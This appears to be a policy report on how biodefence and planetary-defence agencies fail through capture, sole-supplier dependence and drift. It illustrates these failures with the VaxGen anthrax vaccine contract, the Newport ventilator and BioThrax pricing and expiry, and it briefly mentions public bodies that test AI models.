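# How Agencies for Catastrophic Risks Fail: Capture, Contractor Dependence and Drift, and What This Means for a Public AI Safety Agency

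## Agencies for rare disasters and the three ways they can fail

Governments have set up public bodies to guard against disasters that are rare or have never happened, such as a smallpox attack or a large asteroid impact. These are mission agencies, meaning that each exists to achieve one stated result, in this case protection against a particular kind of catastrophe. Most of their work is preparation, such as buying medicines that everyone hopes will never be needed or searching the sky for objects that will probably miss Earth. Decades can pass before any of this preparation is used.

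Agencies for rare disasters can fail in three main ways. The industry an agency deals with may come to steer it (capture). The agency may be unable to do its job without one company (contractor dependence). Or it may move away from its founding purpose because politicians redirect it or money and attention run short (drift). There are well-documented cases at American agencies for biodefence and planetary defence, and the public bodies that now test AI systems face the same dangers.

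### The agencies

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is mainly responsible for preparing the United States for health emergencies. Within HHS, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) plans for epidemics and for attacks with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Part of ASPR, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), pays companies to develop vaccines, drugs and devices for emergencies, many of which have almost no commercial market. Since 2018 ASPR has also run the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medicines, vaccines and equipment. Under Project BioShield, which Congress created in 2004, the government promises to buy certain medical defences if companies succeed in making them.

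NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office oversees the search for near-Earth objects, which are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's orbit. It would also help coordinate the US response if one were on course to hit Earth.

The AI testing bodies are much younger. The US AI centre, a unit of the Commerce Department, is now called CAISSI, its third name. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They get access through voluntary testing agreements, which are contracts that let a public body test an AI company's models and allow the company to withdraw.

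### Why quiet years teach so little

If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, whatever happened the year before, the chance of avoiding it for a four-year term is 0.99 to the fourth power, or about 96%. Over twenty years, the chance is still about 82%. So an official who lets every preparation lapse will finish a four-year term without a disaster exposing the neglect about 24 times in 25, and the agency will usually look as good as a diligent one.

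Quiet years are only weak evidence that an agency is doing good work. Suppose a diligent agency halves the yearly risk of disaster, from 1% to 0.5%. The probability of twenty quiet years is then about 90% under a diligent agency and 82% under a negligent one. An observer who started out thinking the two equally likely should, after those twenty years, put the chance that the agency is diligent at about 53%. Reaching 75% on this evidence alone would take about 218 quiet years.

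That is the favourable case, because it assumes that the agency's work makes the disaster less likely. Much of the work only limits the damage. Filling a warehouse with emergency supplies doesn't change the chance of an earthquake or a new virus, so a year without either is no evidence that the warehouse is full.

Even when a disaster does come, it is only a noisy measure of how well the agency did its job. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, a survey of theories about how legislatures control agencies, describes a common model in which the result of a policy depends partly on what the agency did and partly on chance. Rewarding officials for good results and punishing them for bad ones therefore disciplines them only imperfectly. Gersen's example is a rule requiring automatic seatbelts, which may work less well than expected if people disconnect the belts or drive more aggressively because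 they feel safe. For a road-safety agency, luck can average out over many thousands of crashes a year, but an agency for catastrophes may get only one event in a generation, possibly of a type that nobody had planned for.

Overseers can still check other things, such as the number of doses, their expiry dates, how an agency performs in exercises, and the share of asteroids found so far. But these checks take time, and legislators have little of it. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, a 1989 article by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast on how Congress controls agencies, describes a less time-consuming method that politicians often rely on. They wait for the people a programme is meant to help to notice a problem and complain, which the article calls a "fire alarm", instead of watching the agency themselves.

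Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on outsiders to complain when an agency fails, works well for pensions because a pensioner notices a missing payment within days. It works badly for a vaccine reserve because the people the vaccine would save don't know they will need it and have no reason to visit the warehouse. The outsiders who deal with such an agency regularly are its suppliers, who have reason to complain about a cancelled contract but not about an unnecessary one. Gersen raises a related problem with fire alarms in general. If an agency's policy suits the groups that have access to it, nobody complains, and the agency may even collude with those groups against the legislature's wishes.

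### Capture

Capture occurs when an industry, by its own efforts, steers a public body's decisions toward the industry's interest and away from the public's. The best-known theory of it dates from 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, proposed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. (Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out.)

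Stigler treated regulation as something industries buy from politicians. The state has one resource that no company has, the power to coerce. An industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or fix prices. Political parties need votes and resources, and an industry can offer them campaign money, party workers or legal business for a congressman's law firm.

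Stigler argues that voters put up with this, though they far outnumber any industry, because the gains are concentrated and the costs are spread out. American quotas on imported oil, one of the article's main examples, cost the country about $5 billion a year in higher prices. That was about $25 for each of some 200 million people, too little to make it worthwhile for anyone to study oil policy or organise against it. The quotas were worth the same to the industry as $2.5 billion in cash, half of what everyone else lost. But the winners were few, and each had a great deal at stake. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries will face ten well-funded campaigns for a more cooperative replacement, and the mild gratitude of other voters is not enough to keep that legislator in office.

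Stigler took part of this from the economist Mancur Olson. According to the summary by the economics site ProMarket (2021), a compact group of producers can act together more easily than scattered consumers can. Stigler called it only a plausible conjecture that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into its campaign.

The article's evidence is thinner than its fame suggests. Its best evidence is on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the 48 states, limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, and also where the average railway haul was long, since trucks threatened the railways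 mainly on short journeys. Carrigan and Coglianese report another explanation for the link with long hauls. Long hauls are typical of thinly populated states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people, so the looser limits there may have been sensible policy. They add that within a few years of the article, Congress and the regulators had freed airlines and trucking from much of their economic regulation, while new fields of environmental and consumer protection grew despite business opposition. These developments contradict a strict reading of the article's "as a rule".

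Later versions of the theory are more cautious. Sam Peltzman, an economist who put Stigler's argument into mathematical form in 1976, assumed that officials seek support from consumers as well as producers and so give neither side everything it wants. Peltzman has also argued, as the blog Conversable Economist (2022) reports, that a rule can do good on balance and still favour established firms. For example, a large company can afford to prove that a new drug is safe and effective much more easily than a small one can. An industry's profit from a decision therefore doesn't prove capture, and the history of the stockpile's purchases will require a stricter test.

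Stigler wrote about regulators, but ASPR is mostly a buyer. He reasoned that industries seldom ask for cash because new firms would enter the business and take a share of it. When an agency wants a vaccine that only one firm can make, however, no other firm can take a share, so cash is the obvious thing for that firm to seek. The public's loss is somewhat worse odds in a disaster that will probably not come this decade, which is harder to see than $25 a year in higher fuel prices. By Stigler's logic, buyers of rare-disaster goods should therefore be easier to capture than the airline and trucking regulators of 1971.

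### Contractor dependence

Contractor dependence means that an agency cannot do its job without a particular company, so it cannot credibly refuse that company's terms. The usual sign is a sole-source purchase, in which the government buys from one company without competition, often because no other company can supply what it needs.

Suppose a company can make a dose of vaccine for $10, and a rival would need five years to build a plant and win a licence. If the company asks for $30, the agency must either pay it or go five years without new vaccine, so the company can keep raising its price until the agency would rather wait. In an ordinary market, a price of $30 would attract competitors, but here the government is often the only customer, and a firm that built a second plant would be competing for half of one order. The supplier also needs its only customer, which limits its demands somewhat,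 but it risks losing a contract, while the agency risks being unable to carry out its mission.

This can happen without lobbying, friendship or corruption. Even the most honest officials will still sign the contract, though they might complain about the price. The scarce resource can also be access rather than a product. A body that tests AI models needs access to them, and only the developer can provide it for an unreleased model.

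### Drift

An agency drifts when it moves away from its founding purpose. Political scientists have used "drift" for several quite different processes, and the remedies for them conflict.

In a 1989 article, McCubbins and colleagues ask why Congress doesn't correct an agency that itself departs from the law. A simplified version of their model rates the protection an agency provides on a scale from 0 to 100. The starting level is 0. The President would like 40, the House of Representatives 70 and the Senate 90, and they compromise on a law that sets the level at 60. The agency then delivers 45. The House and the Senate would both vote to restore 60, but the President prefers 45 and vetoes the bill. (The model ignores veto overrides.) At any other level between 40 and 90, at least one of the three will likewise prefer what the agency delivers to the original bargain and block the correction,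 even though all of them can see exactly what the agency has done. If the agency goes outside that range, all three will agree to act, but they will bargain from a new starting point and probably won't arrive at 60 again.

For this reason McCubbins and colleagues recommend using an agency's procedures and structure to restrain it before it acts. The evidence that such restraints work as intended is mixed. Gersen cites Balla's 1998 study of the Health Care Financing Administration, which then ran the main federal health insurance programmes. The study found that public consultation on a new system of paying doctors made the agency more responsive to the doctors who expected to lose fees than to those the system was supposed to benefit.

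The second process starts with the politicians. In a commentary on McCubbins and colleagues in the same law review, Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle argued that the coalition that passes a law must also protect its bargain against later coalitions. Even an obedient agency can abandon the original bargain if the new politicians it answers to want something else. Legislators seem to anticipate this. Gersen reports Volden's finding that American state legislators make more use of boards insulated from political control when they are less certain who will hold power next. Insulation makes it harder for later politicians to redirect an agency, but it also makes the agency harder to correct when it goes wrong by itself.

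The third process is drift. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker 2004) uses the term for a change in what a policy achieves when circumstances change but the policy itself stays much the same. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker 2020) gives examples that include minimum wages that lose value to inflation and regulators with too few inspectors to keep up with the growth of what they inspect. Hacker's main point was that such decay is often deliberate. A 1974 US law exempted from state regulation the health plans that employers financed directly. Employers rushed to set up such plans, and then only had to stop Congress from revising the exemption. Blocking a revision is generally easier than passing one and draws less attention.

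These theories sort into two kinds of drift. In political redirection, later office-holders change what the agency does, says or is for. This is Horn and Shepsle's worry, and it also takes in what Hacker, following the political scientist Kathleen Thelen, calls "conversion", the turning of an existing institution to new purposes without a new law. In erosion the stated purpose stays the same while money, staff, stock or attention fall short of it. That is close to Hacker's drift but a little wider, since a budget cut can erode an agency in a world that hasn't changed at all. The disobedient agency of McCubbins and colleagues can fall on either side. If its appointed head is carrying out a new president's wishes, it is a case of redirection; if its staff have merely stopped trying, of erosion. (Some writers count capture as a further cause of drift. Keeping the two apart makes it easier to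 see who is responsible.)

Hacker also roughly predicts when to expect each kind. Conversion is likely where officials have wide discretion and the policy has few organised supporters. Decay is likely where tight rules keep opponents from bending the policy and political deadlock keeps them from repealing it. By that reasoning, an agency with an exact legal duty, such as finding a given share of asteroids by a given date, is more at risk of decay, while a small office with a loosely worded task and no organised supporters is more at risk of conversion.

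Drift is also harder to correct when disasters are rare. Galvin and Hacker followed labour law, health care, welfare and disability insurance over several decades and found that the groups hurt by drift adapt, and new groups form to press for something better. These groups were responding to lost wages or a lack of insurance, whereas nobody has yet lost anything from an asteroid that a delayed survey failed to find. Galvin and Hacker observe that even in ordinary policy it is hard to rouse voters against inaction, because the argument depends on what would have happened otherwise. It is harder still with preparedness, because voters must also imagine the disaster.

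### Telling the failures apart

Capture, contractor dependence and drift can look alike from outside. It is easier to tell them apart by who gains, who decides and what change would fix the problem than by the damage they cause.

| Failure | Who gains | Who decides | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | An industry, at the public's expense | Officials or legislators who had other options, under the industry's influence | The political support and the career rewards behind the decision |
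| Contractor dependence | The company that cannot be replaced | Officials sign, but the company largely sets the terms | The lack of alternatives: a second supplier, a public plant or a legal power to compel |
| Political redirection | The new office-holders and their supporters | Elected politicians or the people they appoint | Who holds office, or how firmly the law fixes the purpose |
| Erosion | Whoever gets the money instead, often nobody in particular | Often no one, since the shortfall builds up through omissions | Budgets, staffing and routine renewal |

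The entry for capture in the last column comes from Stigler. He thought it was useless for economists to criticize the railway regulators for favouring the railways. In his view, the only way to get different regulators was to change the political support behind them and stop rewarding them for serving the industry.

Suppose an agency spends heavily on one company's antidote while its other supplies run down. If a rival antidote was available and officials passed it over after the company had lobbied them, that points to capture. If no rival existed, the high price points to dependence, and the shortages may be a consequence of it, because the antidote has used up the budget. If a new minister announced that the agency would deal only with poisons from then on, the minister redirected it. If the budget stayed flat for ten years while prices rose, the agency eroded. The spending figures would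 be the same in every case, so telling the cases apart depends mostly on evidence of what alternatives the officials had and who said what to them beforehand.

In practice, one failure often leads to another. Dependence makes capture more likely, because a sole supplier has the profits to pay for lobbying and a strong reason to lobby to remain the sole supplier. Capture can in turn deepen dependence, since keeping out new competitors is among the first things Stigler expected an industry to seek. Erosion leaves an agency with fewer experts of its own, so it relies on what its contractors tell it. It can also drive away a second supplier, who will not keep a factory idle for an order that may never come. Redirection may lead to a revolving door, the movement of people between an industry and the public bodies that buy from it or oversee it, if the new leadership fills the agency's senior posts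 from the companies it deals with.

The four American cases that follow are the first Project BioShield contract, the anthrax vaccine, the neglect of the stockpile and the overdue asteroid survey. This report studies them because they went wrong, so they can show how such agencies fail but not how often. A contract that delivers a working vaccine on time attracts few hearings and little investigative reporting. Estimating a failure rate would require a list of all comparable agencies and contracts, including the successful ones, and it is hard to tell whether an agency is doing its job before the disaster it prepares for has happened.

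## Buying a vaccine that did not yet exist: the failed VaxGen contract

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. The country already had a licensed anthrax vaccine, now called BioThrax, but it required six doses over 18 months and only one company made it. Officials wanted a newer vaccine that would work in three doses or fewer. The government would be almost the only buyer, so HHS ordered the vaccine through Project BioShield. The programme's first and largest contract went to VaxGen, a small Californian company, which never delivered a dose.

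### A guaranteed sale, but no money before delivery

In October 2003, Congress set aside $5.6 billion for ten years of purchases. The Project BioShield Act, which set the rules for spending it, became law the following July. Companies could therefore see that the money to pay them already existed, though Congress could still take some back and did remove $25 million. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2007 report *Project BioShield*, the Department of Homeland Security first had to declare that an agent, such as anthrax, was a material threat to the country. HHS could then, with White House approval, sign a contract for a product still in development, up to eight years before it expected delivery. HHS promised to buy a fixed quantity at a fixed price, but paid only once the product had met the contract's requirements and reached the stockpile. If the company missed its deadline,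 HHS could cancel and pay nothing.

This removed what the Congressional Research Service calls market risk, the danger that a company develops a product and nobody buys it, but the company still bore the development risk that the product would never work.

The development risk is very large for vaccines. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines in the United States, has put the cost of developing one at $500 million to $1.2 billion. VaxGen's contract was worth $877.5 million. At the low end of the FDA's range, a company paying the whole development cost would need a 57% chance of success to break even on average, even if manufacturing the doses cost nothing. At the high end, it would lose money even if success were certain. The government paid for some of the early work on the anthrax vaccine, so the real odds were better, but they were still poor for a company that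 had other projects to pursue.

Large drug companies mostly stayed away, leaving the field largely to small firms, according to *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006) from CIDRAP News, a University of Minnesota news service on infectious disease. The likely reason, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Bush Administration cancels anthrax vaccine contract*, is that the contract was too much of a gamble. Small firms also struggled, and called the time between winning a BioShield contract and getting paid "the valley of death", according to CIDRAP News' *VaxGen stops work on anthrax vaccine, seeks partner*. But VaxGen had less to lose by trying, because its main product had already failed.

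### From contract to cancellation

VaxGen was founded in 1995 to develop an HIV vaccine, which failed. When it turned to biodefence in 2002, it had never brought a product to market. That September the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of HHS that funds early research on such vaccines, hired both VaxGen and a British company, Avecia, to develop a new anthrax vaccine. Using two companies meant that one failure would not end the project. VaxGen told investors that its two development contracts, from 2002 and 2003, were worth $20.9 million and $80.3 million. Both contracts covered VaxGen's costs as it worked, so the government bore the risk at this stage.

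VaxGen was already in trouble when it won the much larger purchase contract. In August 2004 Nasdaq stopped trading its shares. VaxGen's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2007, explains that the company had filed accounts late and had decided that investors should not rely on its published accounts for 2001 to 2003. The company denied any misconduct.

Three months later, on 4 November 2004, HHS agreed to buy 75 million doses of VaxGen's vaccine at $11.70 each, enough for 25 million people. It wanted the first 25 million doses within two years. VaxGen had not yet finished the mid-stage human trials (phase 2) to determine the dose, or the tests of whether the vaccine would last in storage.

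CIDRAP News' *New anthrax vaccine for US stockpile to be delayed* (2006) recounts that VaxGen's vaccine lost its strength within a few months. The active ingredient, a protein called recombinant protective antigen, reacted with the aluminium hydroxide that VaxGen had added to strengthen the immune response. In March 2006 VaxGen said it believed it had fixed the problem. In May HHS moved the deadline for the first deliveries to November 2008, but it also required another animal study and another human trial, both using vaccine made to the standard for licensed products. HHS offered no extra money, and VaxGen's president complained that paying for this work was the greatest challenge the project had faced.

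On 3 November 2006 VaxGen announced that the FDA had stopped the new trial from starting, because the FDA was worried that the vaccine would weaken during the trial and make the results impossible to interpret. Nobody had been harmed. HHS had given VaxGen until 18 December to begin the trial. VaxGen presented new data on 13 December, but the FDA did not lift its hold, and HHS cancelled the contract on 19 December. VaxGen cut its staff from 216 to 28 over the following year.

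Some people thought HHS had given up too soon. CIDRAP News' *Newspaper says lobbying helped sink anthrax vaccine* reports that Phillip Russell, a vaccine expert and former senior biodefence official who had supported the VaxGen programme, blamed politics and said a little more time would probably have been enough. Emergent BioSolutions, the maker of BioThrax, had lobbied against its rival. Russell may be right, but VaxGen's own spokesman conceded when the contract was cancelled that the storage problem still needed work.

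### What the government lost

The government never paid the $877.5 million because VaxGen never delivered anything. It did pay for development through two NIAID contracts with a combined face value of $101.2 million, though NIAID may have paid less. In an April 2007 settlement, NIAID paid VaxGen $11 million under the second contract. HHS also withdrew its finding that VaxGen had defaulted and gave up its right to charge the company for any extra cost of a replacement vaccine. VaxGen's shareholders did worse than the government, as the company had spent about $175 million of its own money, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

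The larger loss was time, because five years after the anthrax letters the country still had no new vaccine. For two of those years, the VaxGen contract had tied up about a quarter of the money BioShield could spend before late 2008. Meanwhile, HHS had bought 10 million doses of BioThrax as a stopgap, at $24.27 each, roughly twice VaxGen's price. After the VaxGen contract failed, BioThrax's maker was still the only supplier of a licensed anthrax vaccine.

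### Why it failed

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, investigated the contract the following year. GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007) puts most weight on timing. ASPR, which ran the purchase (under an earlier name), signed while the vaccine was at a very early stage. One ASPR official had put the chance of success at 80% to 90%, but a senior VaxGen official told GAO that the company's own estimate was 10% to 15%. Industry experts told GAO that a vaccine at that stage generally had a 30% chance of success and was five to eight years from completion. ASPR later judged that the vaccine was no further along when HHS cancelled the contract than at signing.

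HHS disputed much of this. It said that four manufacturers had bid, that it had put the bids through a rigorous technical review, and that companies had told it in 2003 the timetable was achievable. But ASPR officials had told GAO that they had no tools for measuring a product's maturity and had acted out of a sense of urgency, wanting to show the public that a better vaccine was on its way. Officials at NIAID, another part of HHS, told GAO they had thought it was too early to buy the vaccine.

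The purchase also disrupted the development work it depended on. After HHS signed, NIAID cancelled later stages of its development contract with VaxGen to free money for earlier stages that were going badly. HHS denied that the purchase had displaced this support, but the contract and GAO's interviews at NIAID indicated that the development funding had largely stopped.

VaxGen signed the contract knowing the risks. If its chance of success was 10% to 15%, a payment of $877.5 million on delivery was worth only $88 million to $132 million on average. Its officials told GAO that they had counted on ASPR to be flexible about the timetable, and in May 2006 it was. But VaxGen was short of specialists in vaccine storage and formulation, and its chief scientist left during the human trials. NIAID said it had offered to pay for outside experts and VaxGen had declined, while VaxGen said NIAID had refused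 to fund the work that an expert panel recommended. VaxGen was also short of money. The law let HHS advance up to 10% of the contract price, or almost $88 million, but ASPR turned down VaxGen's request for an advance.

Another problem was that the requirements for emergency use were still unsettled when HHS signed the contract. The contract assumed that in an emergency people would receive the unlicensed vaccine under the rules for experimental drugs. Each person would have to give written consent, and doctors would have to report on them as in a trial. This would be impractical for millions of people after an attack, so the BioShield Act created a simpler procedure, emergency use authorisation. Because this procedure relaxed the safeguards at the time of use, it could demand more evidence beforehand. The FDA published draft guidance on it in June 2005, seven months after HHS had signed with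 VaxGen. NIAID had assumed that a BioShield product needed to be about 30% of the way to a licence, but it read the guidance as describing a product 85% to 90% of the way there.

HHS replied that a manufacturer is responsible for finding out what the FDA wants, and that VaxGen did not ask about emergency use until December 2005. This is a fair criticism of VaxGen but a weaker defence of HHS, which had fixed the price and delivery date before anyone knew how much testing the vaccine would need.

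VaxGen also blamed the stopgap purchases of BioThrax. The law allows emergency use of an unlicensed product only when no adequate, approved alternative is available, and the FDA told the company in January 2006 that its vaccine would be used only after the BioThrax ran out. HHS accepted that the purchases made the new vaccine less likely to be used, but denied that they raised the standard of evidence. It added that, by VaxGen's reasoning, the government could never buy an existing medicine while a better one was in development. HHS has the stronger argument, because it would have been reckless to leave the country without any vaccine while waiting for one that would probably fail.

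By October 2007 HHS had not completed a formal review of the lessons from the VaxGen contract, although it was planning to buy the same type of vaccine again. GAO recommended that HHS settle how a product would be used, and all critical requirements, before signing any future contract. GAO later closed that recommendation as not implemented because HHS had taken some action, but not enough.

### Paying for progress

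On the day HHS cancelled VaxGen's contract, President George W. Bush signed a law to fix BioShield. The law created BARDA, which could pay for the later stages of development, before a product was ready for a BioShield purchase. It also let HHS pay up to half of a BioShield contract's price at agreed milestones, such as completing a trial, instead of paying everything on delivery.

Suppose again that a company must spend $500 million to develop a vaccine priced at $877.5 million. If it can collect half the price at milestones before it learns whether the vaccine works, the chance of success it needs to break even falls from 57% to about 14%. It also has cash to keep going when a test has to be repeated. But the government takes on much of the risk. If the vaccine fails at the last step, the government loses about $439 million, whereas under the old rules it would have lost nothing.

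Milestone payments would not have solved all of VaxGen's problems. They might have let the company afford the extra tests, but its vaccine was unstable, and more money would not have made 25 million doses in two years realistic. Such payments also don't help much when a company can finish a product but would rather not, as BARDA found when it tried to buy ventilators.

### The Newport ventilator

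Planners had known since the early 2000s that a severe pandemic could leave hospitals short of ventilators, the machines that breathe for patients whose lungs are failing. In 2008 BARDA began looking for a company to design a cheap, portable one that staff with little training could use. It received only a couple of bids, according to ProPublica's *Taxpayers Paid Millions to Design a Low-Cost Ventilator for a Pandemic*, and in September 2010 it chose Newport Medical Instruments, a small Californian company. The contract was worth $6.4 million, payable at milestones, according to ProPublica, or $6.7 million according to the official announcement. The target price was under $3,000 a machine, when comparable portable ventilators cost $6,000 to $30,000, according to Infection Control Today's *BARDA Funds Development of Next-Generation Portable Ventilators*.

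In May 2012 Covidien, a much larger medical device company with its own line of ventilators, bought Newport for $108 million. Newport's lead designer told ProPublica that Covidien asked him to finish the project with no staff, and he left for another job. Covidien asked BARDA for more money and got almost $2 million, but then abandoned the project without delivering any ventilators to the stockpile.

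The companies and the press disagree about why the ventilator contract failed. According to the Star Tribune, the New York Times reported that Covidien executives had called the design "not sufficiently profitable". Medtronic, which bought Covidien in 2015, blames Newport. *Medtronic responds to NY Times story about failed ventilator contract* (Whooley, 2020) reports Medtronic's account that Covidien had found "significant gaps" between what Newport had promised and what it could deliver, that the machine could not be built near the target cost, and that it lacked the FDA approval for newborns that the contract required. Medtronic also said that it had no part in the contract, which it claimed had ended nearly three years before it bought Covidien. That would mean 2012, whereas the Times put the cancellation in 2014.

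Both explanations could be true, since a machine that costs too much to build won't make a profit at a fixed price. Still, the target price was not unrealistic. In 2014 BARDA started again with a subsidiary of the Dutch company Philips, under a $13.8 million contract. In September 2019 HHS ordered 10,000 of the resulting ventilators at $3,280 each, about 9% above Newport's target.

The stockpile also had none of those ventilators at the end of March 2020, when Covid-19 was spreading quickly and the country needed them, although the FDA had cleared the Philips design in July 2019. Philips was making and selling more expensive commercial versions around the world. HHS accepted that its contract permitted this, since Philips had until September 2022 to complete the order. Yet in 2008 BARDA had asked bidders to show that they could supply 10,000 machines within six months and to pledge to honour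 government contracts during a pandemic.

### Did the repair work?

BioShield's wider record is better than the ventilators suggest. By June 2007, HHS had signed five BioShield contracts, including VaxGen's, for products still in development, and no contractor had delivered anything. The other four contracts were for two anthrax treatments, a botulism antitoxin and a smallpox vaccine for people who could not safely take the older one. All four products later reached the stockpile, and the FDA licensed them between 2012 and 2019.

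It is hard to say how much of this is due to milestone payments. HHS had signed three of the four contracts in the summer of 2006, before the new law, so payment on delivery did not make every project fail. Those three orders were also far smaller, at 10,000 to 200,000 doses, than VaxGen's 75 million. The smallpox vaccine, ordered in June 2007, is a better test because it was a large order (20 million doses) placed under the new rules. But it is only one case, and nobody can know whether it would have failed under the old rules.

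### The conditions for this kind of failure

The VaxGen contract is not a clear case of capture, contractor dependence or drift. ASPR chose VaxGen from four bidders and was doing what Congress had created BioShield to do. But the contract's failure prolonged the country's dependence on BioThrax, which a working second vaccine would have ended.

The contract's failure was possible, first, because the government was the only likely customer. A company developing an ordinary vaccine may recover from a delay by selling to someone else, and it can show investors a market. VaxGen had only one sale to make and would receive all the money at the end. Such terms deter companies with better options and attract those willing to accept a high risk of failure, so the buyer needs to be especially good at judging whether a bidder can deliver.

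ASPR had no way of measuring how far along the vaccine was, and it did not wait for NIAID, which had been working with VaxGen for two years. It was also under pressure to act, and a signed contract for 75 million doses is much easier to show to the public than another year of storage tests. ASPR placed its whole order with VaxGen, which was riskier than NIAID's approach of backing two companies. If each of two vaccines has an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 51%.

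The Newport case adds a problem that better judgement at the start would not have prevented. BARDA could pay a company to make progress but could not make its next owner want to finish. Medtronic says the government kept all the designs and equipment from the project. BARDA had no factory to use them in, so it had to find another company and begin again.

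## Dependence on one supplier: the anthrax vaccine and the Baltimore plant

The failure of the VaxGen contract left HHS dependent on Emergent BioSolutions for anthrax vaccine. Emergent also depended on the U.S. government, because its vaccine, BioThrax, had only two large users: HHS and the Defense Department, which gave it to troops. Economists call a market with one seller and one buyer a bilateral monopoly. Both sides lose heavily without a deal, and they have to bargain over the price because there is no competitor's price to go by.

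### What a sole supplier can charge

A standard model of bargaining, based on the work of the mathematician John Nash, gives the price of a dose as

price = c + s × (V − B − c)

Here c is the supplier's cost, V is what the dose is worth to the agency, and B is what the agency would gain from its next-best option if the talks failed. The agency will pay at most V − B, because above that price its next-best option is the better deal. The supplier won't accept less than c. The supplier's share of the gap between those two limits is s, which ranges from 0 to 1.

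In an invented example, a dose costs $10 to make and is worth $60 to the agency, and the two sides split the gap equally, so that s is one half. If a second licensed company would sell an equally good vaccine for $15, the agency's next-best option is worth $45, and the formula gives a price of $12.50. If the only alternative is to wait five years for a rival, and that is worth $20 to the agency, the price rises to $25. With no alternative, the price is $35, even though the dose still costs $10 to make.

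The supplier's dependence on the agency lowers the price a little. If $6 of the supplier's $10 cost covers a factory and staff that it must pay for even without an order, it will accept anything above $4 rather than lose its only customer. When the agency has no other supplier either, the price falls from $35 to $32, still far above the price with a competitor.

Emergent's prices fit this model only loosely. Emergent BioSolutions (2007) announced a contract for 18.75 million doses and gave the value of two earlier orders. Scrip's *Emergent extends BioThrax and R&D agreement with US government* and Powers (2011), in *Emergent BioSolutions Lands $1.25B BioThrax Contract*, report the next two contracts.

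| Contract | Doses | Value | Price per dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5 million | $123 million | $24.60 |
| 2006 | 5 million | $120 million | $24.00 |
| 2007 | 18.75 million | $400 million, or $434 million with a longer shelf life | $21.33 or $23.15 |
| 2008 | 14.5 million | $364 million to $404 million | $25.10 to $27.86 |
| 2011 | 44.75 million | up to $1.25 billion | up to $27.93 |

VaxGen's failure took away HHS's best alternative, so the model predicts a higher price in the next contract. The price instead fell in 2007, perhaps because the order was nearly four times as large as the one before. By 2011 it had risen by 21% to 31%, depending on which 2007 price is used, while consumer prices rose by about 9%. The increase could reflect market power or higher costs, and we can't tell which from the prices alone. VaxGen's much lower price isn't a useful comparison because the company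 never delivered any vaccine. The clearer effect of dependence was that HHS had to keep buying from the same supplier.

### How expiry makes a purchase permanent

In 2007 BioThrax had a shelf life of three years, so an agency had to replace a third of its doses each year to keep its stock at a constant size.

A stock of 75 million doses, the quantity HHS had ordered from VaxGen, would need 18.75 million new doses a year if the vaccine had a four-year shelf life. These would cost $400 million at the 2007 price. With a three-year shelf life, the stock would need 25 million doses a year, costing $533 million. According to GAO, the actual stockpile held about 10 million doses in June 2007, and the 18.75 million doses in that year's contract were to arrive over three years. Replacing a stock of 10 million every three years would take about 3.3 million doses a year, costing roughly $71 million.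 Emergent could not have supplied the larger stock because its plant in Lansing, Michigan, made only 7 to 8 million doses a year. Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News reports that BARDA agreed to pay the company up to $107 million to raise this to 26 million.

A longer shelf life saves the buyer money by reducing the seller's sales. In the illustration, a fourth year of shelf life saves the government $133 million a year and reduces the supplier's revenue by the same amount. The 2007 contract addressed this conflict by giving Emergent a share of the savings. Under its text, posted on the filings site CapEdge, HHS would withhold part of the price of each dose, about $34 million in total, until the FDA approved four-year dating. Approval would lower the price of a dose from $7.11 to $5.79 per year of shelf life, even after HHS paid the withheld money. Emergent seems to have needed little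 incentive, since it had applied to the FDA for the longer shelf life nine months before signing the contract.

By then, HHS was about to lose most of the vaccine it had bought. GAO found in 2007 that three lots of BioThrax, worth over $12 million, had expired. Another 28 lots, worth about $123 million, would expire in 2008, and 25 more, worth about $106 million, in 2009. Together these lots were worth about $241 million, almost exactly what HHS had paid for its first 10 million doses.

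GAO called this waste and proposed that HHS and the Defense Department keep a single stock. The military would use the oldest doses first, and Emergent would replace them with fresh ones. All the parties, including Emergent, agreed that this would reduce waste. But HHS saw problems with moving money between departments, and the two departments used different legal powers to protect Emergent from lawsuits.

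GAO estimated that the government could lose over $100 million a year to expired vaccine. HHS replied that sharing vaccine with the military could save at most $25 million, and that a dose that expires unused is not necessarily wasted. GAO pointed out that the military had bought about $55 million of BioThrax in the 2006 contract year, more than double HHS's figure. HHS was right that an unused dose can still have been useful, because it provides protection in the same way as fire insurance in a year without a fire. But soldiers were going to need vaccine anyway, so HHS could have stockpiled the same doses for civilians for a couple of years before passing them to the military. Military demand limits that saving to about $55 million. GAO acknowledged that saving closer to $100 million would also require HHS to reconsider how large a stock it needed.

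HHS was reluctant to give up even the expired lots. FDA rules forbid the use of expired vaccine, but officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which then ran the stockpile, told GAO that ASPR had asked them to keep the three lots in case of an emergency. HHS denied ever planning to use them and said they were in quarantine.

### A factory kept in reserve

HHS also tried paying for the capacity to make vaccines, which avoids the problem of expiring doses. From 2012 it paid Emergent to keep a plant in the Bayview area of Baltimore ready for emergencies. But an idle plant is hard to keep ready, because people who have never run it at full scale don't know how to.

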